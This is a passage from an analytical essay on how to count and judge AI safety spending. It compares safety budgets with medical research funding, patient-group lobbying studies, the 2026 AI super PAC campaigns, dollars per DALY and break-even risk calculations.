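Double counting is probably a small problem for the philanthropic total. In 2025, the smaller funds that are most likely to pass on other funders' money gave about $20 million, less than 4 percent of the total. Even if all of that money came from the larger funders, the corrected total would still be over $500 million. Adding NIH's category totals would be far more misleading because the categories overlap.

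Computing power often has no agreed price. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own service. A researcher who would otherwise have bought $50,000 of the service saves that amount, but the credits cost the company less. If its gross margin were 40 percent, the figure Epoch AI gives for Anthropic in 2025, it would spend $30,000 to provide them, or less if some went unused. The problem is bigger inside a large company, where a safety team may use thousands of chips that the company already owns. Their cost could be counted as the electricity, a share of the purchase price, or the income the company would have earned by renting them out.

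High salaries cause a similar distortion. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* points out that when a researcher leaves a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, measured spending can rise about tenfold even though the same person is doing the work. Part of the growth in safety spending since then may reflect higher pay rather than more research.

### One budget under three definitions

The table below shows how much the definition can matter within one imaginary company that spends $10 billion a year. About 42 percent of that goes to computing power for research and development, as at Anthropic in 2025. Staff costs bring total research and development spending to $6 billion. The split of that $6 billion among the five kinds of work is invented.

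| Kind of work | Cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling future systems that are more capable than people | $100 million | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and studying how models work inside | $200 million | no | yes | yes |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $600 million | no | no | yes |
| Making models more reliable and harder to hack | $300 million | no | no | yes |
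| All other research and development | $4,800 million | no | no | no |
| **Safety spending** | | **$100 million** | **$300 million** | **$1,200 million** |
| Share of research and development | | 1.7% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of all expenses | | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Dollars of other research per dollar of safety | | 59 | 19 | 4 |

The company spends the same money in every column. A critic could accurately say that it devotes 1 percent of its budget to safety, and its press office could accurately say 20 percent of its research. The ratio in the last row changes most because counting an item as safety also removes it from the total that safety is compared with.

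A fourth approach would count only what the company would not have spent for commercial reasons. Suppose customers' demands explain 90 percent of the spending on instructions, refusals, reliability and security. The remaining 10 percent, or $90 million, would raise the middle total to $390 million, which is 6.5 percent of research and development. This is the most useful figure for someone who wants to know how much a company sacrifices for safety. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because no one outside the company knows what it would otherwise have done, and the company may not know either.

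A comparison of spending with burden should count spending on the same harms that the burden figure includes. Someone estimating the expected burden of extinction should count the money meant to prevent extinction, which is close to the narrow or middle column. Someone using the broad total should add cyberattacks, harmful chatbot conversations and other present damage to the burden. Comparing narrow spending with a broad burden makes AI safety look more neglected than it is, and comparing broad spending with a narrow burden makes it look better funded than it is.

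For real companies, the choice of definition can affect the total more than all philanthropic giving does. Anthropic's research computing came to $4.1 billion in 2025. Applying the imaginary budget's shares of 1.7 percent and 20 percent would give about $70 million and $820 million, though these shares are not estimates of what Anthropic did. The larger sum exceeds that year's whole philanthropic total and covers only one company's computing. A world total is therefore of limited use if it leaves out companies or includes them without a definition.

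The total also affects whether more spending is justified. If tractability is 0.01, as in the earlier calculations, and the risk is the superforecasters' median of about 0.05 percent per decade, more spending passes a US agency's test only while the world spends less than about $1.6 billion a year. Philanthropists and governments together spent well under that in 2025, but the forecast for philanthropy alone in 2026 is above it. At the AI experts' median of 0.4 percent, the limit is about $13 billion a year. A narrow count should remain far below that, but a broad count that includes all the large companies might not.

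Philanthropy's $1.8 billion includes journalism, policy and training, so research could still receive less than $1.6 billion. Anyone relying on the superforecasters therefore can't tell whether more money is justified until someone counts research separately. The tractability figure also has to match the spending count it is used with. If most of the money that only a broad count includes pays for product improvements, doubling the broad total will probably do less to prevent a catastrophe than doubling the narrow one.

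### What a funding count should publish

No single definition will satisfy everyone, but a count can give readers enough information to apply their own. Its publishers should follow these rules:

1. **State the harm and the definition.** Say whether the count concerns extinction, all catastrophes or present harms too, and give a narrow, a middle and a broad total.
2. **List every grant or project.** NIH publishes the projects behind its category totals, so researchers can check for overlaps. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that collects AI safety grants from public sources, does something similar for philanthropy.
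3. **Separate research from other work.** Give policy, training, journalism and campaigns their own lines.
4. **Choose one point in time.** Record either the year of the grant or the year of the spending, and keep pledges and forecasts out of both.
5. **Count money where it enters the field.** Record later transfers between funders, but leave them out of the total.
6. **Show mixed work twice.** Give its full cost and the fraction assigned to safety, with the reason for that fraction.
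7. **Report computing power in physical units.** Give the number of chip-hours as well as a dollar value, and say which price the value uses.
8. **Give the denominator.** Say whether a percentage refers to research, computing power or all expenses, and for which year.
9. **Mark the estimates.** Give a range for each one and explain how someone arrived at it.

Foundations could follow most of these rules now, because they already keep a record of each grant. Companies would have to label projects by purpose, and they have reasons to count too many as safety research. Outside auditors could check a sample of projects, including some that the company had classed as capability research. Any government that adopted the AI Futures Project's proposal for a minimum share of computing power would need such checks, since a company could otherwise meet a 25 percent requirement by relabeling existing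 work as safety research.

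## How advocacy and lobbying move research money

Political pressure is one reason funders change research budgets, and even a complete count of safety spending would not show how it influenced the amounts they chose. Such pressure increased funding for Alzheimer's research, and many people who call AI safety underfunded hope for a similar increase. Sociologists and economists have measured how much patient groups shift medical research money and which diseases get less as a result.

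### What patient groups gained

The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012). Best collected data on research spending by NIH and the Defense Department and on deaths from each disease, along with the tax records of disease charities and advocates' testimony to Congress. *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* (Thomas, 2012) reports that the number of large nonprofits campaigning on diseases grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

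Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that for every $1,000 advocates spent on lobbying, their disease received on average $25,000 more in research money the next year. The science writer Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), warns that nobody can separate cause from effect in these figures.

Best's model does not rule out the possibility that an earlier scientific discovery increased both lobbying and funding. If scientists discover the gene behind a disease, patients' families have a reason to lobby, because a treatment seems possible, and scientists have better projects to propose. Funding might then rise even if the families did nothing. The model does account for deaths, since a growing death toll could also increase both lobbying and funding. It also compares lobbying with the following year's funding, so the new money cannot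 have attracted the lobbyists.

### How "dollars per death" became a standard

AIDS activists campaigned against a weak early response to the epidemic, and AIDS eventually received more research money than any other disease. Advocates for other diseases compared their funding with that for AIDS. In 1984 Rose Kushner, who campaigned for breast cancer research, complained that NIH spent about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds*. Other groups divided research money by the number of people a disease killed and protested that their diseases got too few "dollars per death".

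Members of Congress liked the measure because it seemed fair and was easy to explain. They pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to mortality, but NIH officials preferred to let the science guide funding. Best (2019) finds in *Ranking Diseases* that funding did become more closely related to mortality, although the relationship was still weak in 2006.

Lobbying therefore helped produce the burden comparisons that researchers now use to judge it. Congress wanted a way to rank diseases because advocates kept making competing claims. Once a ranking exists, anyone can use it in a campaign. In its 1998 report, the Institute of Medicine defended NIH's way of setting priorities, but the journalist Michael Fumento cited a chart of dollars per death in the report's appendix as proof that NIH spent too much on AIDS, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV.

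Kushner's comparison also shows why spending per patient can mislead when a danger is growing. In 1984 AIDS had few patients, so the spending looked excessive. By 1995 the disease was killing 45,000 Americans a year.

AI safety would look even worse by this standard. Philanthropists were expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026 to prevent a catastrophe that has killed nobody, so dollars per death would be infinite. Counting expected deaths gives a very different result, so campaigners on either side could choose the measure that supports their case. A 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years comes to 8.2 million expected deaths a year, or about $220 per expected death. At the superforecasters' median of roughly 0.05 percent per decade, the figure is about $4,400.

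### Which diseases lost out

Before the rise of patient groups, policymakers mostly thought of research money as going to the scientists with the best proposals, for everyone's benefit. Best argues that advocates taught policymakers to think of it as going to patients. That made it matter whether the patients seemed to deserve help. Many people blame lung cancer on smoking and liver cancer on drinking, and both diseases received smaller funding increases than Best's model predicted from the number of deaths they caused and the advocacy for them.

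Patients with diseases that kill quickly have little time to campaign. Hughes (2013) recounts in *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* that in 2007 Representative Anna Eshoo asked Richard Sklar, a friend with pancreatic cancer, why nobody had contacted her about the disease. "Because they're dead," he said. About three quarters of patients with pancreatic cancer died within a year of diagnosis.

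Eshoo later introduced a bill to spend $888 million over five years on pancreatic cancer alone. Scientists objected that Congress was overriding NIH's judgement, and the sponsors removed the money and extended the bill to other hard-to-treat cancers. The scientists were also right that pancreatic cancer is harder to study than breast cancer, because it causes no noticeable symptoms until late. Its small budget may have resulted partly from weak lobbying and partly from a reasonable response to poor scientific prospects.

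The Los Angeles Times also lists cervical cancer and sickle cell anaemia among the losers, and describes NIH funding as close to a zero-sum game, in which one disease gains at another's expense. But Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, concludes that disease lobbying rarely became zero-sum and that it worked best while NIH's budget was growing. Both can be right, because a disease can receive more money while its share of the budget falls. If NIH's budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and a disease's funding rises from $100 million to $150 million, its researchers have 50% more money but a smaller share of the total. Research that was not aimed at a particular disease also ended up with a slightly smaller share of a much larger budget.

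Philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so campaigns for different kinds of safety research may not have competed much for money so far. They could compete more if the AI companies' share prices fall and donors have less to give.

### How lobbying reached NIH's budget for rare diseases

Hegde and Sampat dealt with the problem of cause and effect more thoroughly in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015). They studied 955 diseases from 1998 to 2008. They call the diseases rare, though the list includes familiar ones such as Parkinson's disease. In the lobbying reports that organisations must file with the Senate, they found 52 groups that had spent at least $10,000 on lobbying in a single half-year and had declared an interest in research on one or more of the diseases, so most of the 955 had no lobby of their own.

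They traced the influence in two steps:

1. Lobbying brings more "soft earmarks". These are passages in the reports that accompany Congress's spending bills, urging NIH to support research on a particular disease.
2. NIH responds with calls for proposals on that disease, and funds more research through them.

NIH has good reason to respond because it depends on the same members of Congress for its money, as Hegde explains in an interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014).

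Hegde and Sampat improved on a simple comparison mainly by comparing each disease with itself over time. Some diseases always have richer patients or more sympathetic victims, which could bring them both more lobbying and more money. Such permanent differences cannot explain why a disease received more earmarks after its advocates spent more than usual. They also removed the effect of changes that affected all diseases in a given year, such as growth in NIH's budget, and accounted for deaths and scientific papers in the previous year.

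If a scientific discovery had caused both the lobbying and the extra funding, scientists' own proposals should have brought in more money too. Hegde and Sampat found a clear relationship between earmarks and money from targeted calls, but not between earmarks and money from scientists' own proposals. Once they included earmarks in the model, lobbying had no further relationship with either kind of funding, which fits the idea that lobbying works through Congress. However, the margins of error for the two kinds of grant overlap, so the difference between them is less certain than it looks.

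Discoveries may still explain some of the effect. Scientists found the genetic cause of Rett syndrome, a severe brain disorder, in 1999. Papers on it numbered 52 that year, 54 in 2000 and 122 in 2001. If families lobbied in 1999 and NIH put out a call in 2000, the 1999 paper count would not yet have reflected how promising the field had become, and the model would have counted all of the increase as an effect of the lobbying.

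Lobbying and earmarks had a modest overall effect. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* estimates that they accounted for 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Targeted calls make up less than a third of NIH's grants, which limits how much money Congress can move through them. But NIH's budgets persist, so a disease that gains money through a campaign may keep it long after the campaign ends.

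Hegde and Sampat suggest that lobbying may be useful because it informs Congress. Advocates spent more when deaths rose, and their lobbying was more likely to be associated with changes in funding when the science was promising. But a 10 percent rise in deaths from a disease was associated with only about 0.5 percent more lobbying the next year. Across all 955 diseases, deaths, hospital use and scientific papers together accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in lobbying. Adding each disease's permanent characteristics raised that to 90 percent. Advocates may give Congress useful information about a disease, but whether a disease has advocates depends mostly on factors other than these three measures.

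### Scientific promise, revenue and patients' race

Companies also decide which diseases to study, and they have different motives. Cabral and colleagues compared NIH funding for their 96 diseases with the number of clinical trials that companies sponsored. They used deaths to measure burden, scientific papers to measure promise, and spending on treatment to measure potential revenue. They also calculated how much larger a share of deaths each disease caused among Black Americans than among white Americans. In their fullest model, the differences between diseases were as follows:

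| Difference between two otherwise similar diseases | NIH funding | Company trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more deaths | +0.25% | +0.16% |
| 1% more scientific papers | +0.28% (may be chance) | +0.44% |
| 1% more spending on treatment | +0.10% (may be chance) | +0.14% |
| Black-to-white ratio higher by 1 | +21% | −20% |

Companies ran more trials where scientists had published more and where patients and insurers spent more. Cabral and colleagues conclude that NIH, unlike companies, does not follow revenue. That is plausible for a public agency, but the margin of error around the NIH estimate of 0.10 includes the companies' estimate of 0.14, so the difference could be due to chance.

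Companies ran fewer trials on diseases that disproportionately affect Black Americans, such as sickle cell disease, while NIH spent more on them. Cabral and colleagues estimate that the additional NIH money made up for only about a tenth of the companies' shortfall in dollars. It might have made up for about 80 percent of the missing trials, because public research tends to lead to later company trials. Publicly funded trials showed no clear shortfall of the same kind, which counts against one explanation they considered, that companies avoid these diseases because Black patients are harder to recruit.

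This result and Best's finding that sickle cell anaemia lost out on funding could both be true. Best looked at how funding changed as lobbying grew, while Cabral and colleagues compared diseases with similar death tolls. A disease could get more money than its deaths predict and still fall behind others whose advocates were better organised.

Cabral and colleagues do not measure lobbying, so some of NIH's apparent concern for Black patients could be a response to political pressure. HIV, for example, disproportionately affects Black Americans, and HIV activists were among the most effective in American medicine. The study's main NIH figures also cover only research that the agency asked for, the kind of funding that Hegde and Sampat found responds to earmarks.

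They tested how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain away the result for race. For NIH, it would have to be 7 to 10 times as closely related to race as the factors they measured, so one missing factor is unlikely to explain the whole result. But they applied the test only to race, so it is little help in judging the results for deaths or scientific promise. They also compared diseases with each other, so a permanent trait such as stigma could still distort their estimates. Hegde and Sampat avoided this problem by comparing each disease with itself. Scientific papers are also an awkward measure of promise, because a disease that received generous funding in the past will have more of them.

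### A few donors and two campaigns

A patient group seeking research money has to persuade Congress, but a handful of people decide most philanthropic spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the main funders' total in 2025 and was expected to supply 56 percent in 2026. The three largest funders together were expected to provide about 90 percent. If Coefficient Giving alone halved its AI grants in 2026, the field would lose 28 percent of its philanthropic money.

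This makes the field's priorities easy to change. One funder can take up a neglected problem without waiting for an election, but its mistakes can also affect most of the field. When NIH neglects a disease, critics in Congress and rival patient groups complain. A researcher whose ideas the largest AI safety funder dislikes has few other places to apply.

The concentration of funding also makes the influence of advocacy harder to measure. In the medical studies, charities paid for the lobbying and taxpayers paid for the research, but in AI safety the same philanthropists often pay for both. If research and campaigning grow together, that may only show that these donors care about AI risk. Testing whether campaigns attract money requires data on government or company budgets, which the campaigners do not control.

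The 2026 US midterm elections brought a much larger group of donors into the argument. They gave mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two networks:

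- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic had given $20 million to the nonprofit behind it by July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

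Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That limits Anthropic's direct role in the races, though a donation that covers other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

The industry network raised more money than the safety network, over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the safety network had spent more by late June, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Sledge puts the two networks' spending for and against Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries.

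Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not necessarily reject the cause. Leading the Future then spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it was unlikely to change who won. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not decide most people's votes, but that the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong AI laws. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that industry groups accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused.

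Both sides fought mainly over rules for AI companies, whereas patient groups often ask Congress for money for a named disease. New rules could still raise safety spending, for example by requiring companies to test their models or set aside computing power. Stan, Sledge and Hashim trace the campaign money to candidates and votes, but none of them connects it to a change in any safety research budget. The Congress elected in November 2026 has not yet passed a budget that could show such a change.

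### Correcting neglect or inflating a favoured risk

Advocacy can correct neglect, as it did with AIDS. Patients forced officials to take a growing epidemic seriously, and the research that followed produced drugs that have saved many lives. The case for AI safety advocacy is similar. Companies gain from moving fast, the benefits of safety are spread across everyone, and much of the harm would fall on people who cannot lobby, including those not yet born. Pancreatic cancer patients faced a milder version of this last problem because they had little time to speak for themselves.

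The comparison is limited because if AI causes extinction, it will kill everyone alive at the time, so living people have reason enough to campaign. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. But fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to Hashim and colleagues. Broad but weak support rarely produces a strong lobby without help from donors.

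Lung cancer is deadly, yet funding for research on it rose by less than the number of patients justified, partly because other patients were easier to sympathise with. AI risk could likewise draw money away from less dramatic dangers, since it appeals to wealthy people in the technology industry. Future generations also cannot correct the people who campaign for them, whereas patients can tell a charity that it has misunderstood what they need.

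The source of the money does not show which description fits AI safety, and funders on either side could be right about the risk. An AI company might support regulation because it fears its own technology or because the rules would hurt its competitors more. A donor might oppose regulation to protect an investment or because they believe the danger is small.

A better way to tell whether advocacy corrects neglect or inflates favoured risks is to see where the extra money goes. Correcting neglect should mostly help problems that receive less than their burden and tractability justify, and so narrow the gaps between problems. Inflating favoured risks should widen those gaps by adding money where there is already too much. In medicine the evidence is mixed. Funding came to match mortality more closely overall, but stigmatised diseases fell behind. Nobody can yet apply this test to AI with confidence,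 because people disagree about how much money the field should get.

### What a proper test would need

Researchers could still measure whether advocacy moves money towards AI safety, even if they cannot say whether it should. A study modelled on Hegde and Sampat's would compare AI with other risks, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and cyberattacks, over a number of years:

ln(budget) = *r* + *t* + b × ln(advocacy) + c × burden + d × scientific promise

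The term *r* stands for the permanent characteristics of each risk, and *t* for changes that affect every risk in the same year. Advocacy, burden and scientific promise are measured in the year before the budget. The main estimate is *b*, the percentage by which a budget rises when advocacy for that risk grows by 1 percent.

The first requirement is dated records of advocacy, which already exist in part for elections. Transformer (2026), a publication about AI policy, lists super PAC payments by date, candidate and side. Lobbying reports would be more useful, because they can show who asked Congress for research money and who asked for rules. Some donors will remain hidden. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* notes that Public First's nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's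 investigation, reports that the industry network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

Second, researchers need yearly budgets for each risk, using the same definition of research throughout. They should separate programmes that officials create for a particular risk from grants that scientists propose themselves. If advocacy works as it did at NIH, it should mainly affect the officials' programmes. An increase in both would suggest that something else, such as a scientific advance or a frightening incident, had made the subject more attractive.

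The hardest requirement is finding variation in advocacy that is unrelated to the danger itself. More capable AI systems may increase concern about AI, campaign spending and research spending all at once. Public First's founder, Brad Carson, told NOTUS that his side had "85% of the public sentiment" before most of the election money was spent. If safety budgets now grow, public opinion might have caused the increase even without the campaign.

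Committee seats in Congress offer one possible way to measure political influence on research funding. Lab Online's *Politics and research grants* describes a study estimating that members of the committees that set NIH's budget steered $1.7 billion, more than 4 percent of NIH's money, towards their own constituencies in 2001 and 2002. The Washington Examiner's *Stealth earmarks undermine NIH’s merit system* reports that public universities and small businesses in the districts of members on the key subcommittee received 9 percent more grants than those elsewhere. Seats often open because a member retires or loses an election, which has nothing to do with the danger from AI. Researchers could therefore check whether universities with AI safety groups receive more federal money after their representative joins such a committee. Lobbying is only one part of the political influence this would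 measure, and the results could be skewed if members who already care about AI seek out the seats.

Researchers could also estimate the effect of advocacy from unexpected gifts to advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency donation in 2021 was so large because cryptocurrency prices had boomed, not because AI had become more dangerous. Suppose such a windfall raised advocacy for AI safety by 50 percent, and government research budgets for AI safety then grew 5 percent more than those for other risks. Each extra 1 percent of advocacy would have brought roughly 0.1 percent more research money. Donations funded by gains in AI company shares would be much less suitable, because share prices tend to rise when AI becomes more capable, which may also increase the risk.

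Researchers should also test whether funding affects later lobbying. If this year's budget predicts next year's lobbying better than lobbying predicts the budget, advocates are probably responding to the funding. Hegde and Sampat found little sign of this for diseases once they controlled for changes common to all diseases.

Even with good records, the small number of cases would be a problem. Tracking ten risks for ten years would give 100 observations, about a hundredth of Hegde and Sampat's 9,550. All else being equal, the margins of error would be about ten times as wide, so the study could miss an effect as large as the one they found for rare diseases. Adding budgets from several countries would help if advocates in different countries acted at different times.

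## Which tests can be run for AI risk

The shortage of cases that would weaken a study of lobbying also weakens the standard regression, which compares dozens of diseases. AI risk is one problem with no record of past catastrophes. Some other tests need much less data:

| Test | What it needs | Whether AI can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across problems | Dozens of comparable problems, each with a burden and a budget | Not at present |
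| Dollars per DALY | One burden figure and a rate to compare with | Yes, once someone chooses a probability |
| Break-even probability | One budget and a rate to compare with | Yes, if the budget has a clear definition |
| Divergence between shares | The share of burden and of funding for each of several AI risks | In part |
| Response to change | The same estimates and budgets, repeated for years | Only if someone starts collecting them |

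### Fitting a line with too few points

The slope that Ballreich and colleagues found for 46 diseases, 0.546, has a margin of error of about 0.26 either way. If researchers instead compared AI with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and those four points varied as much as the diseases do, the margin would be about 2.1 either way. They could not tell whether funders ignore burden, follow it in proportion or do something else.

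The four budgets would also be hard to compare. Governments reduce the danger of nuclear war mainly through diplomacy and arms control, so a research budget captures little of their effort. A climate budget could include anything from ice cores to solar panels. A virus designed with AI falls under two of the four problems.

Comparing only two risks avoids the regression but is no more conclusive. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* sorts the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended to 89 organisations. About 86 percent of the money went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity, a ratio of 12 to 1. Ord's estimates of a 10 percent risk from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics give a ratio of about 3 to 1. Relative to biosecurity, AI therefore received almost four times as much as it would if funding were proportional to risk. But one fund can reasonably leave biosecurity to others,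 so the test would need the budgets of all funders.

Researchers could get more data points by splitting AI risk into kinds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. If 24 data points varied as much as the diseases did, the margin of error would be about 0.37, which is tolerable.

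The AI risks, however, vary much less than disease burdens do. Ischaemic heart disease causes about 350 times as many DALYs in the United States as tuberculosis, while the experts' probabilities of a catastrophe range from a little over 5 percent to 21.5 percent, a factor of about four. With the points so close together, the slope would be hard to estimate, and the margin would grow to about 1.5. Splitting AI into kinds also removes the comparison with other problems, so the test could not show whether AI safety as a whole gets too little funding.

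A more practical option is to keep the line fitted to the published figures on disease burden and NIH funding, and see where AI would fall. A 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years comes to 13.2 million expected DALYs a year in the United States, and for that burden the line predicts about $1.2 billion a year from NIH. But diseases with similar burdens get very different amounts, and a 95 percent range for a single new problem runs from about $100 million to $15 billion. This test could therefore detect only extreme underfunding or overfunding. It also extends the line beyond the data, because no disease in the sample has a burden that large.

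### Dollars per DALY

A simpler method is to work out how much a funder spends per DALY and apply the same rate to AI. In 2019, NIH's budget was $39.4 billion and Americans lost 111 million DALYs to all diseases and injuries, which is about $355 per DALY. Multiplying that rate by the 13.2 million DALYs expected from AI gives about $4.7 billion a year for AI safety research.

This is four times the $1.2 billion that the line predicts for the same burden. The line reflects the fact that NIH spends less per DALY on larger problems, while the average rate is the same for every DALY. Someone who accepts the fair-share principle should therefore prefer the $4.7 billion figure, while someone who only wants AI treated as NIH treats a large disease should prefer the $1.2 billion.

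NIH's average also hides enormous differences. The table applies the rates for particular diseases to the same 13.2 million DALYs:

| Rate | Dollars per DALY | Implied AI budget a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $22 | $0.3 billion |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $161 | $2.1 billion |
| NIH average | $355 | $4.7 billion |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | $1,183 | $16 billion |
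| HIV/AIDS | $7,312 | $97 billion |
| Jones's 1 percent of GDP | about $23,500 | $310 billion |

Parity with HIV/AIDS would mean spending $97 billion on AI safety research, while parity with chronic lung disease would mean spending $0.3 billion, so campaigners and opponents could each pick a disease that suits their argument. The HIV/AIDS rate is partly an artefact, because NIH's research on the disease also helps patients abroad, whose DALYs are missing from the calculation. The average across diseases is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on choosing one disease.

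Jones's 1 percent of GDP is 66 times what the NIH average implies, mainly because Jones starts from what people would pay to stay alive, while the NIH rate of $355 is based on what Congress already spends on health research, whether or not that is enough. At $10 million per life and 40 remaining years, a year of life is worth $250,000, about 700 times the NIH rate.

These two prices are consistent, because research removes only a small part of a burden. NIH's budget pays for itself if it eventually prevents 0.14 percent of the DALYs that Americans lose in a year, since $355 is 0.14 percent of $250,000. An AI budget of $4.7 billion a year would pay for itself if it removed 0.14 percent of the risk. A budget of $310 billion would have to remove more than 9 percent.

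The figures also cover different kinds of spending. The NIH figure includes only research, not what Americans spend on doctors, hospitals and drugs, whereas Jones's includes every kind of mitigation. A fair comparison with Jones's total would add the cost of treatment and prevention to the health figure, which would raise the rate well above $355.

So $4.7 billion is a reasonable estimate only of what AI safety research would get if Congress treated an expected DALY from AI like an average DALY from disease. The estimate assumes a 1 percent risk and is proportional to it. At a risk of 0.1 percent it is $470 million, and at 10 percent it is $47 billion, more than the whole NIH budget in 2019.

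### The break-even probability

Because people disagree so much about the probability, it helps to run the calculation backwards. Instead of choosing a risk and working out a budget, we can take the present budget and ask what risk would justify it at NIH's rate:

break-even probability = (spending per year × number of years) / (dollars per DALY × years of life at stake)

Philanthropists were expected to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, which at that rate comes to $18 billion over ten years. Americans have about 13.2 billion years of life at stake, worth $4.7 trillion at $355 per year. The $18 billion given over a decade is about 0.38 percent of that value.

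AI safety gets less funding per expected DALY than American health research if the risk is above the break-even value, and more if it is below. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament had a median estimate of about 0.4 percent per decade, almost exactly the break-even value. The superforecasters' median was far below it, at 0.05 percent.

A major advantage of this method is that people can use it without first agreeing on how large the risk is. But this version counts only American lives, although the $1.8 billion comes from donors worldwide and would protect everyone. It also leaves out government and company spending on AI safety.

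To correct the first mismatch, we need the world's spending on health research and the world's burden, 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. NIH's budget alone gives a lower limit, because the world cannot spend less on health research than one of its agencies does. The table adds two round figures for the true total, which are assumptions and not estimates. The last column supposes that governments and companies raise total spending on AI safety to $10 billion a year:

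| Health research used for comparison | Dollars per DALY | Break-even risk per decade, $1.8 billion a year | Break-even risk per decade, $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, American lives only | $355 | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| NIH alone, all lives | $14 | 0.39% | 2.2% |
| $100 billion worldwide, all lives | $36 | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| $250 billion worldwide, all lives | $89 | 0.06% | 0.3% |

By coincidence, the lower limit gives nearly the same answer as the American calculation. Since the actual worldwide total must be larger than NIH's budget, the break-even risk for $1.8 billion must be below 0.39 percent. Counting lives worldwide therefore strengthens the case that AI safety is underfunded, because although the world spends much less on health research per DALY than the United States does, AI puts 25 times as many people at risk.

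Counting company money, by contrast, raises the break-even risk. If the health total includes drug companies, the AI total has to include AI companies. If these totals are $250 billion for health and $10 billion for AI, the break-even risk is 0.3 percent per decade, slightly below the AI experts' median and well above the superforecasters'. A narrow definition of company safety research would lower it again.

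The result also depends on the yardstick. With Jones's guess of 0.01 for tractability, the value-of-life test justifies spending more than $1.8 billion if the risk is above about 0.05 percent per decade. At NIH's American rate, the break-even risk is seven times that. Someone could therefore consistently hold that AI safety already gets more than its share compared with health research and that society should spend more on both.

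All these figures depend on the assumption that a dollar of AI safety research removes the same share of its burden as a dollar of health research. If it removed half as much, the risk would have to be twice as large to justify spending at the same rate for a funder who cares about results.

### Measuring the mismatch among AI risks

A funder who has already settled on a total for AI safety may want to know whether the money goes to the right AI risks. This is a question about shares, and Schmallenbach and colleagues offer a method in their study of medical research. Their measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to compare two sets of shares. If *r* is a risk's share of the research money and *b* its share of the burden, the divergence is

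sum over all risks of r × ln(r / b)

Take three invented AI risks:

| Risk | Share of burden (*b*) | Share of funding (*r*) | r × ln(r / b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **0.27** |

Risk A causes half the burden and gets a fifth of the money, and these shares are reversed for risk C. Moving a tenth of the whole budget from C to A would reduce the divergence from 0.27 to 0.12.

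Schmallenbach and colleagues put the burden first and add up b × ln(b / r) instead. Both versions give 0.27 in the example because A and C mirror each other, but they usually differ. If A's share of the money fell to 0.01 and B's rose to 0.49, the version in the table would give 0.66 and theirs would give 1.63. Their version increases more when a large risk gets almost nothing, so it suits a search for neglected risks, but it becomes infinite if a risk gets no money. To check that tiny shares had not distorted their results, Schmallenbach and colleagues repeated the analysis without shares below 1 percent and again after adding a small amount to every category.

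A single divergence value means little by itself because it depends on the categories used. Splitting a category can raise the divergence and never lowers it. Schmallenbach and colleagues found a divergence of 0.18 for health research in 2021 and project 0.27 for 2050. The invented example also gives 0.27, but the two values aren't comparable because the health study used 16 disease categories. The measure therefore works best for following one list of risks over time. It also depends only on how funding is divided, so doubling every budget would leave it unchanged.

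### Where real shares could come from

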